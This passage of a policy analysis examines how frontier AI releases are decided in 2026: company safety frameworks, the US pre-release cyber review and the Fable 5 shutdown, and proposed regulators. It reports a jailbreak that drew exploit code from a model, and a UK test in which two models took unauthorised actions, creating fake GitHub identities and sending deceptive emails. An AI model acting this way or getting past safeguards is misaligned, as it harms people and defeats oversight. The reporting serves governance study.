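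The formal review did not produce the decision to restrict Mythos's release. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the system card that the restriction did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the separate process under that policy, experts wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determined how the model changed the previous Risk Report. The conclusion was that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would be low even if it released Mythos to everyone.

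So the policy would apparently have allowed a general release, because cyberattacks were not among the dangers it covered. The old version had listed them only as something to keep assessing, and Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 dropped even that. Six weeks later, Anthropic held back its best model largely because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

Anthropic was more cautious than its rules required, which is to its credit. But outsiders can't expect the same next time, because they don't know how it reached the decision. Anthropic writes only that "we decided" to restrict the model. It doesn't name the people involved, the options they considered or anyone who argued for a wider release. As with the GPT-6.1 model that OpenAI held back in September, the most important decision may have been made outside the procedure designed for it.

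Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Outsiders saw part of the evidence before the decision. Anthropic gave the model to external testers, including government organisations, and used their results. Its technical staff and an internal stress-testing team could read the full written argument, including the passages removed from the public version. When Anthropic published the update on 7 April, it had promised to show those passages to some external reviewers but had not yet done so.

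### When the clock starts

There is also a dispute about whether Anthropic published this assessment on time. Under the policy then in force, it had to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* points out that many launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, had been using Mythos for several weeks before 7 April.

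The post argues that this early access was probably a public deployment, and that Anthropic therefore missed its deadline. Anthropic could reply that a small research preview is not public. But it seems to have treated the 7 April launch as public, even though that launch added only about 40 organisations and the model was still not on general sale. The policy contained no definition that would settle the question.

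A second deadline covered internal use and gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after "determining" that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. According to the post, it is unclear whether Mythos qualified, and a bigger problem is that the company had no deadline for making the determination. In the July version, the 30 days still start only when Anthropic makes that determination.

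According to the post, the missed deadline itself probably did little harm, and there is no evidence that anyone delayed the determination on purpose. But whoever decides when a review officially begins can also delay when outsiders learn about a risk. This matters most when a model is used internally, because the public may not know it exists.

### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind gives the decision to councils. Under the framework it published in February 2025, staff assess a model that comes close to a dangerous capability level and draw up a plan to address the risk. Bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council then review and approve the plan. If the model has reached the level, general release must wait until the appropriate governance body finds the company's safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported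 by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

These councils have more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group because they approve rather than recommend. But Google did not specify which council would handle a given model or who could overrule it, so an outsider would struggle to tell who was responsible for a particular release. Google has since revised the framework, and in October 2026 it published an account of its release of Gemini 4 Argon. Like OpenAI's system card for Astra, the account is the company's own description of its decision, so readers can't tell from it how hard anyone argued against launching.

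Google's internal use of AI has received some outside scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had not made it remove anything important to its conclusions. The study assessed this risk across the four companies over one month and was not part of the approval of any model.

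Amazon has the simplest arrangement. Under its framework, also from February 2025, the team that tests a model reports any result above a critical threshold to senior leadership. The leaders approve the safeguards and consider the safety evaluation when deciding whether to launch the model.

Leaders who also approve the safeguards can presumably ask for better ones, although the phrase "go/no-go" suggests a closed rule. The framework's weakness is that it provides for no separate body between the testers and the executives. The testers' report goes to a group that includes the executive in charge of developing the model, who has an obvious interest in launching it. Amazon planned to publish safety information with the launch, too late for outsiders to affect the decision.

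### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

Total scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the best practices and the median was largest for governance, where the best practices would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. This is somewhat encouraging, because companies can appoint people and assign powers without waiting for a scientific advance.

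One part of the governance score covers "advisory and challenge functions", the people inside a company who can advise managers on risk and contest their decisions, such as a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score for having such an officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Internal audit was nearly as rare, with seven of the 12 companies scoring zero.

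A company that scores zero for the risk officer can still have a body able to object, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or Google DeepMind's councils. Anthropic's 75% doesn't show that its officer has ever refused anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may differ from practice, that they checked whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that the scoring involves judgement. One of them had also helped devise the risk management model they based the criteria on, so companies that organise safety differently may score badly for that reason alone.

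The Mythos decision illustrates the first of these limits. Someone grading Anthropic's policy in March 2026 could not have predicted the April restriction from it. The 34% figure is also out of date because it describes the policy before the February rewrite.

Publishing a weak framework may be the safer choice for a company. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A violation is harder to show when the framework says "may consider" instead of "will". Stelling and colleagues found wording like "may consider" in most of the frameworks, including on whether to pause development, and often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto.

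### Evaluators with employee-level access

Reading a company's framework reveals less than watching the company apply it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that the direction was right but the details still needed work. The promise is separate from the companies' later agreement with the White House to hire outside auditors.

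Giving an evaluator an employee's access could fix a problem with the reviews METR did in the spring, for which Anthropic chose the documents and answered questions about them. The evaluator could look for evidence that the company hadn't thought to include or had preferred to leave out. They could also be present while the company was still preparing a launch, instead of receiving the report after the decision.

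It is less clear what she could do about a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI companies, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. The promise, as they describe it, covers access but doesn't include a right to take a concern to the board.

Anthropic employees have only a limited route to the directors. Under the July policy, staff can report suspected violations, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. Management investigates and gives the board a summary every quarter. It must tell the board promptly if it confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk. A report goes straight to a director only if it concerns the officer's own conduct. The channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an evaluator who thought Anthropic had followed every rule but was still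 about to release something dangerous would have no violation to report.

An evaluator who objects to a release might do best to publish her objection. Anthropic's formal external reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise write what they like, including about the company's conduct. If evaluators with employee-level access get the same freedom, they could publicly say a clear "no", as the FDA's advisers did over aducanumab. They may have only a few days to do so before a launch.

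## The US government's pre-release review of 2026

Unlike an outside evaluator, the US government can take an AI model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, three days after launching them. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary government review.

### Executive Order 14409

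The review comes from Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump signed the order on 2 June and gave three departments 60 days to design the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

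The agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model crosses the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

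The order doesn't specify what officials should do with what they learn. They don't have to make a recommendation, and nobody has to approve the release. Trump also ruled out using Section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. On paper, the company still decides whether to release a model, and the government's only formal decision is whether the model is covered. That depends only on the model's hacking ability, so a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon would not be reviewed if it was bad at cyberattacks.

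Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, industry figures and advisers such as the investor David Sacks lobbied against the earlier language. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a launch. He also said the order applied to models with a real jump in hacking ability, not to every new version.

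Observers worried about the order for opposite reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the review to impose "soft mandates" on companies. Events in June gave more support to the second worry.

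Both companies in those events had shown their models to the government before launch:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) | Sam Altman discusses GPT-5.6 at the White House |
| 12 June | Disables both models after the Commerce Department's directive | |
| 26 June | Gets permission to restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
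| 30 June – 1 July | Commerce lifts the controls and Fable 5 returns | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 generally |

### How Anthropic came to disable Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

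Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everybody.

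Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. According to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), officials had also asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei had resisted.

In its report, Amazon framed the question as whether someone could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought officials should have asked whether an attacker would gain anything by doing so. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders could repeat many of them. Anthropic also suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.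 If that is right, and any successful bypass is enough to recall a model, no company can keep a capable one on sale.

It is less clear who in the administration decided to act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote the letter of 26 June that allowed Mythos 5 back for "certain trusted partners", and announced the end of the controls four days later. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the talks, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. US officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

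By default, therefore, both models would stay off until the government was satisfied, with no announced end date. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so this default was very bad for it, and like Oregon's voters facing closed schools, it had reason to accept terms it didn't like. It considered the bypass minor, but still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for joint research.

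Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, a better-informed Commerce Department might have left Fable on the market. Stopping first and investigating afterwards can still be justified when a report like Amazon's arrives, since a dangerous jailbreak could spread in hours. But the shutdown lasted 19 days, and the letter gave no reasons, which made it harder for Anthropic to answer the concern quickly.

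The directive did not violate the ban on mandatory licensing in Trump's order, because that ban limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce relied on export controls, in what the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the first known use of its kind. When Lutnick withdrew them, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The United States had therefore required a licence to export the models for almost three weeks, although its review process officially required none.

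### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the launch but didn't expect the government to approve customers one by one. The concerns came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, adds that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model.

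Altman told his staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI was vaguer in public. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had shared the partners' participation with the government. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Formally, OpenAI made the decision and could have refused. But on the day it agreed, Anthropic's best public model was still offline, and Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request it had received. Like the voters in Banks's version of the school budget model, OpenAI couldn't know what would happen if it said no, and a company in this position may well treat a request as an order. OpenAI said cooperating was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it.

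The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-5.6 was below its Critical level for cyberattacks, and said its own uncertainty about the model's abilities was one reason for a phased release. So the government's request probably made the first group of customers smaller, but it is hard to say how much the request delayed the public release.

Both companies disliked the case-by-case approach and afterwards pressed the administration to write down a process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so under a clear and fair law. Google seems to have learned from the experience, and announced on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

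### When the 30 days begin and end

Under Trump's order, the 30 days count back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, so the developer chooses both when to hand the model over and when the review should end. As the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the total wait can be longer than 30 days.

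Suppose a company gives officials access to a model on 1 March and plans to share it with partners on 31 March and release it publicly at the end of April. If the testers find a serious flaw on 28 March, they have three days to persuade the company to change its plan. The order leaves open whether officials get another 30 days to test the new version if the company retrains the model in April. They would need at least some of that time, because retraining can change what a model can do.

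The best time to start a review is also debatable. In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to launch. Officials learn more about what customers will actually use by testing a nearly finished model. But by then the company has probably told its customers to expect the model, so a finding is much harder to act on than it would have been in January.

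The order has no procedure for extending the review. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the GPT-5.6 episode showed how little anyone had settled about when the review period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens if time runs out.

If the government doesn't respond, the company should legally be free to release its model, because the order doesn't require permission. De Mooy wants the government to say so explicitly. She proposes a maximum review period, after which the company may go ahead unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Each review would end with written reasons and one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law.

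Either default gives someone a reason to stall:

| If time runs out | Who can gain by stalling | What officials must do to prevent a release |
|---|---|---|
| The company may release the model | A developer who answers questions slowly | Act before the deadline and give a legal basis |
| The company must keep waiting | An official who doesn't want to take responsibility | Nothing |

The second row describes the problem that OpenAI tried to avoid by denying its Safety Advisory Group a "filibuster". De Mooy's default is better in this respect, because an official who wants to stop a launch has to say so. It would work badly if the agencies had too few testers, or if a company spent three of the four weeks arranging access. Pausing the four-week period while testers wait for the developer to answer them would address the delays but not the shortage of testers.

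A deadline also gives a company less certainty if the government can intervene afterwards. Officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the Commerce Department still acted three days after the launch. New evidence can justify that, and Amazon's report was apparently new to the government. But companies can't rely much on the end of a review unless they know what kind of evidence could reopen it.

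### What became known of the framework in August

The White House said it had finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies, including those three, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it, and most of what outsiders learned that week came from people who had attended or heard about the meetings.

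Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. A covered model is closed-source (outsiders can't download it), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. Officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Officials from several offices carry out the review, so companies and members of Congress have no single agency to hold responsible.

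The limit on employees could be the most important of these rules, because a company content to use a model internally has little reason to hurry a review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads the rule as requiring a company's own staff to restrict their use of the model while officials examine it. That would cover internal use before release, which most proposals for outside review have missed, but only for the last month and only if the company volunteers.

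Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were outside the framework. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said they might include them later. The exemption spared smaller developers a review, but some of them feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. It also left out the Chinese open models that, by Nolan's account, worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review could do little about them.

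### What the government has reason to keep secret

Trump's order classifies the tests and the threshold. There is a good case for hiding the tests. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them and so avoid a review, and a detailed list could show attackers which weaknesses the government fears most. A secret government test also takes away the advantage that the developer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model gets from designing his own test.

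Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify than hiding the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving. The second reason is weak, since an agency can publish a rule and revise it later. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another policy group, filed a freedom of information request for the framework.

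De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

- *What makes a model covered?* Developers should be able to predict this before they finish training.
- *How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?*
- *Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?* About 100 had it when she wrote, and the government had published no criteria.
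- *What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong?* She wants written reasons, a stated way out of a restriction and an appeal to a different authority.
- *What will the public learn, and when?*

The order answers only part of the first two questions. The director of the NSA makes the determination, and access lasts up to 30 days. An answer to the fourth question would have helped Anthropic in June.

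The first question is the hardest to answer without giving away the tests. Some laws and bills set a threshold for the computing power used in training, such as 10²⁶ operations. A developer can calculate this figure in advance, but cheap additional training can make a model much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. A secret test of hacking ability catches such a model but gives the developer no warning. De Mooy suggests using a public measure to decide which models get a closer look, then testing what those models can do. She points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key-length thresholds but kept its assessment methods classified.

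Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a secret threshold also lets the government widen or narrow the review without telling anyone. An administration could adjust the threshold to favour a company or to avoid a fight with it.

De Mooy says the public should get, at a minimum, yearly statistics on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, plus prompt notice of any restriction. An attacker probably couldn't use the fact that officials reviewed nine models and attached conditions to two, for example. Such figures would not show whether the conditions were sensible, but they would show whether the reviews ever change launches. In June, however, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models.

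### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page agreement isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

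The accord covers how companies supervise themselves and gives the government no say over a launch. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that this monitoring works. The team and the outside reviewer report to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

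The reports to the board could fix a weakness at OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group has no direct way to report to the directors' safety committee. But the team and the auditor report on whether a company's controls work in general, and neither has to give an opinion before a particular release.

The companies agreed on dates when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

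| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for controls on how models behave |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The last two dates coincide, so the committee could meet to review standards that the company had finished the same week. The auditor would have had a month at most. At a first meeting on that schedule, the committee could check that the arrangements exist but could hardly show that they work.

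The officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the White House had released by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. By December it was helping to set the companies' deadlines, a form of oversight, but there was no penalty for missing one.

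The task force's main product will be a report to Trump on the risks of AI, due within 120 days. Gold reported on 15 October that the task force had adopted its charter (*White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026), so the report is due in early or mid-February, depending on which date the 120 days run from. The charter allows an extension. The task force will also consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would give companies a regular channel for sending officials reports like Amazon's.

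This makes the task force a review body for AI policy that proposes what Trump considers. Some of its conclusions may already be settled. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials told the Wall Street Journal the task force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Representative Lori Trahan, who has sponsored a bill for a regulator with binding powers, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

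### Testing without approval in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and reports what it finds, but it doesn't approve releases. It helped attack Fable's safeguards before its June launch, and took no part in the decision to launch.

In the summer the institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July, as Nolan reports. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the episode reflected badly on its precautions as well as on the models. It said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that it was building new network controls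 and live monitoring.

Publishing this let other laboratories check their own tests for the same problem. An institute that cannot approve models can more easily publish bad news about one, because it never told the public that the model was fit for release. American officials who clear a model after 30 days will have a decision to defend. The company can advertise that it passed, which De Mooy expects to be one of the main attractions of a voluntary review.

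The drawback is that the institute can't make a company delay a release. It ran out of time to finish testing GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI launched the model on schedule. If the institute finds a danger that a company dismisses, it has to persuade someone with the power to act. That can be enough, as Amazon's researchers had no authority over Fable 5 either, yet the public lost access to it for 19 days after the US government learned of their report.

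## Proposed review bodies for frontier AI

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market, but it had no published procedure for deciding when to do so. A House of Commons committee discussed the case for a British power to stop releases in its November report *Guardrails for growth*. Several American proposals from 2026 would link testing to such a power. They differ on who writes the tests, who pays the reviewers and who makes the final decision.

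Before Fable, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had already sketched a "release gate" where regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a risky model. If the tests did not show that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, the regulators could demand more tests, safeguards or training. The developer would therefore have to show that the model was safe. Thiokol had worked under a similar rule until the night before Challenger's launch, when its managers felt they had to prove instead that the booster would fail.

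### A standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. He asks the United States to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate researchers and a lot of computing power.

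The body would decide which models count as "frontier" by setting minimum scores on a group of benchmarks. It would also write the safety tests, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on those that concern national security. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months. Companies would help develop them at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

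Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, much as they already can under the federal review. Once the assessment had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

TechCentral, a South African news site, reports that independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. In his essay, Hassabis promises only that the board would include such experts and people from the open-source community, and he doesn't explain who would appoint them. This is a large gap, because Kennedy's replacement of all 17 vaccine advisers suggests that whoever picks the experts can strongly influence their advice, even if none of them works for the industry. Hassabis also describes no appeal process for a company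 whose model fails or for a tester who thinks a model should have failed.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), but it apparently did not exist by early December.

### How the government supervises FINRA

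FINRA is less independent than the term "self-regulation" suggests. About 3,000 firms belong to it and pay its fees, and a firm generally has to join before it can sell shares and bonds to the public. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA's rules and its decisions about individual firms.

FINRA normally submits proposed rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. The SEC has up to 240 days to decide on a contested change, and if it misses the deadline, the change counts as approved. FINRA therefore has proposal power and a favourable default outcome. But the SEC can amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, so it doesn't have to wait for a proposal it likes.

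A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. Otherwise the firm could go out of business before any public official had looked at its case.

An AI company that failed a compulsory test would face a similar problem. If its appeal took six months, the company could win and still have lost much of the model's commercial life.

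### When a pass becomes a condition of sale

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the standards body would supply evidence and the company would decide whether to launch. In the compulsory stage, the test result would largely determine that decision.

Suppose the body tries 1,000 attacks on a model's safeguards and four succeed. The company can sell the model if the rules allow five successes, but not if they allow three. The official who signs the certificate has nothing left to decide, because the people who chose the attacks and the pass mark already made the decision, perhaps months earlier and without this model in mind. The same body also set the benchmark scores that brought the model under the rules, so it would act as gatekeeper, supply the evidence and, in effect, decide.

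A fixed pass mark is harder to bend for a favoured company than an official's judgement the night before a launch. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, an authority also gets better evidence if it commits to a strict standard in advance.

A pass mark covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic restricted Mythos because of dangers that neither company tracked under its own policy. A body that could only apply its published tests might have had to pass both models.

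Copying the SEC's supervision of FINRA would not easily solve this. If the new body replaced its tests every three months and its supervisor took 240 days to review each set, the body would have replaced the tests twice before getting an answer. The SEC also publishes proposed rules for comment, which would defeat the purpose of a secret test. A supervisor could approve the general method in public and leave the individual tests to the body, but then no outsider would check the tests that determine the result. It could instead hire experts to check the secret tests, but the government would then need many of the scarce specialists that industry funding was supposed to attract.

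The new body's funding would also be riskier than FINRA's. Few of FINRA's 3,000 firms could hurt it much by leaving, but if five AI companies split the cost of the new body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. A compulsory fee would stop a company from threatening to withdraw its money, though the five would still have plenty of opportunity to lobby.

Appeals would mostly correct tests that are unreasonably strict, because a company that passes a weak test has no reason to appeal.

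Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticises the voluntary stage. TechCentral quotes him as saying that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He points out that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Hassabis wants to make the tests compulsory once they work, but he doesn't say who would judge that, and a company that expects to fail has a reason to keep finding faults in the tests.

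### Anthropic's proposal for a government veto

Five weeks before Hassabis's essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed giving the government the final say. He called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's summary of the plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes a somewhat lighter check. Developers would test their own models and publish a summary of the results. Each would also have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of those tests and of the developer's risk reports. Government and industry would set standards for the evaluators.

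The government could "block or deter" a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and could impose fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A company could work out in advance whether the rules applied to it, which would be harder under Hassabis's plan because the standards body could keep changing the benchmarks.

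Commentators compare Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the plan appears to have a different default. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under Anthropic's plan, officials could stop a dangerous release, but companies apparently wouldn't have to wait for permission, so a model would go on sale if officials were slow or had too few staff.

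Anthropic also asked for safeguards to prevent misuse of the blocking power. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable arrived two days after Amodei's essay.

OpenAI published a blueprint eight days before Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint can't block a launch.

Amodei went further on 30 November with a new outline, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, and would place independent evaluators inside companies. It might also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. These rules would cover internal use, which a review tied to launches would not cover. Amodei still rejects a full pause. Representative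 Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so.

### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the three main bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. In that version, a Commerce official would license and oversee private "independent verification organizations", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Companies that broke its transparency and reporting rules could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

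*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about the June draft, describes how these verifiers would work. They would monitor a company's risks continuously and report to the government at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Unlike Anthropic in June, the company would get a hearing before losing its product. If no attorney general went to court, the release would go ahead despite the verifier's objection.

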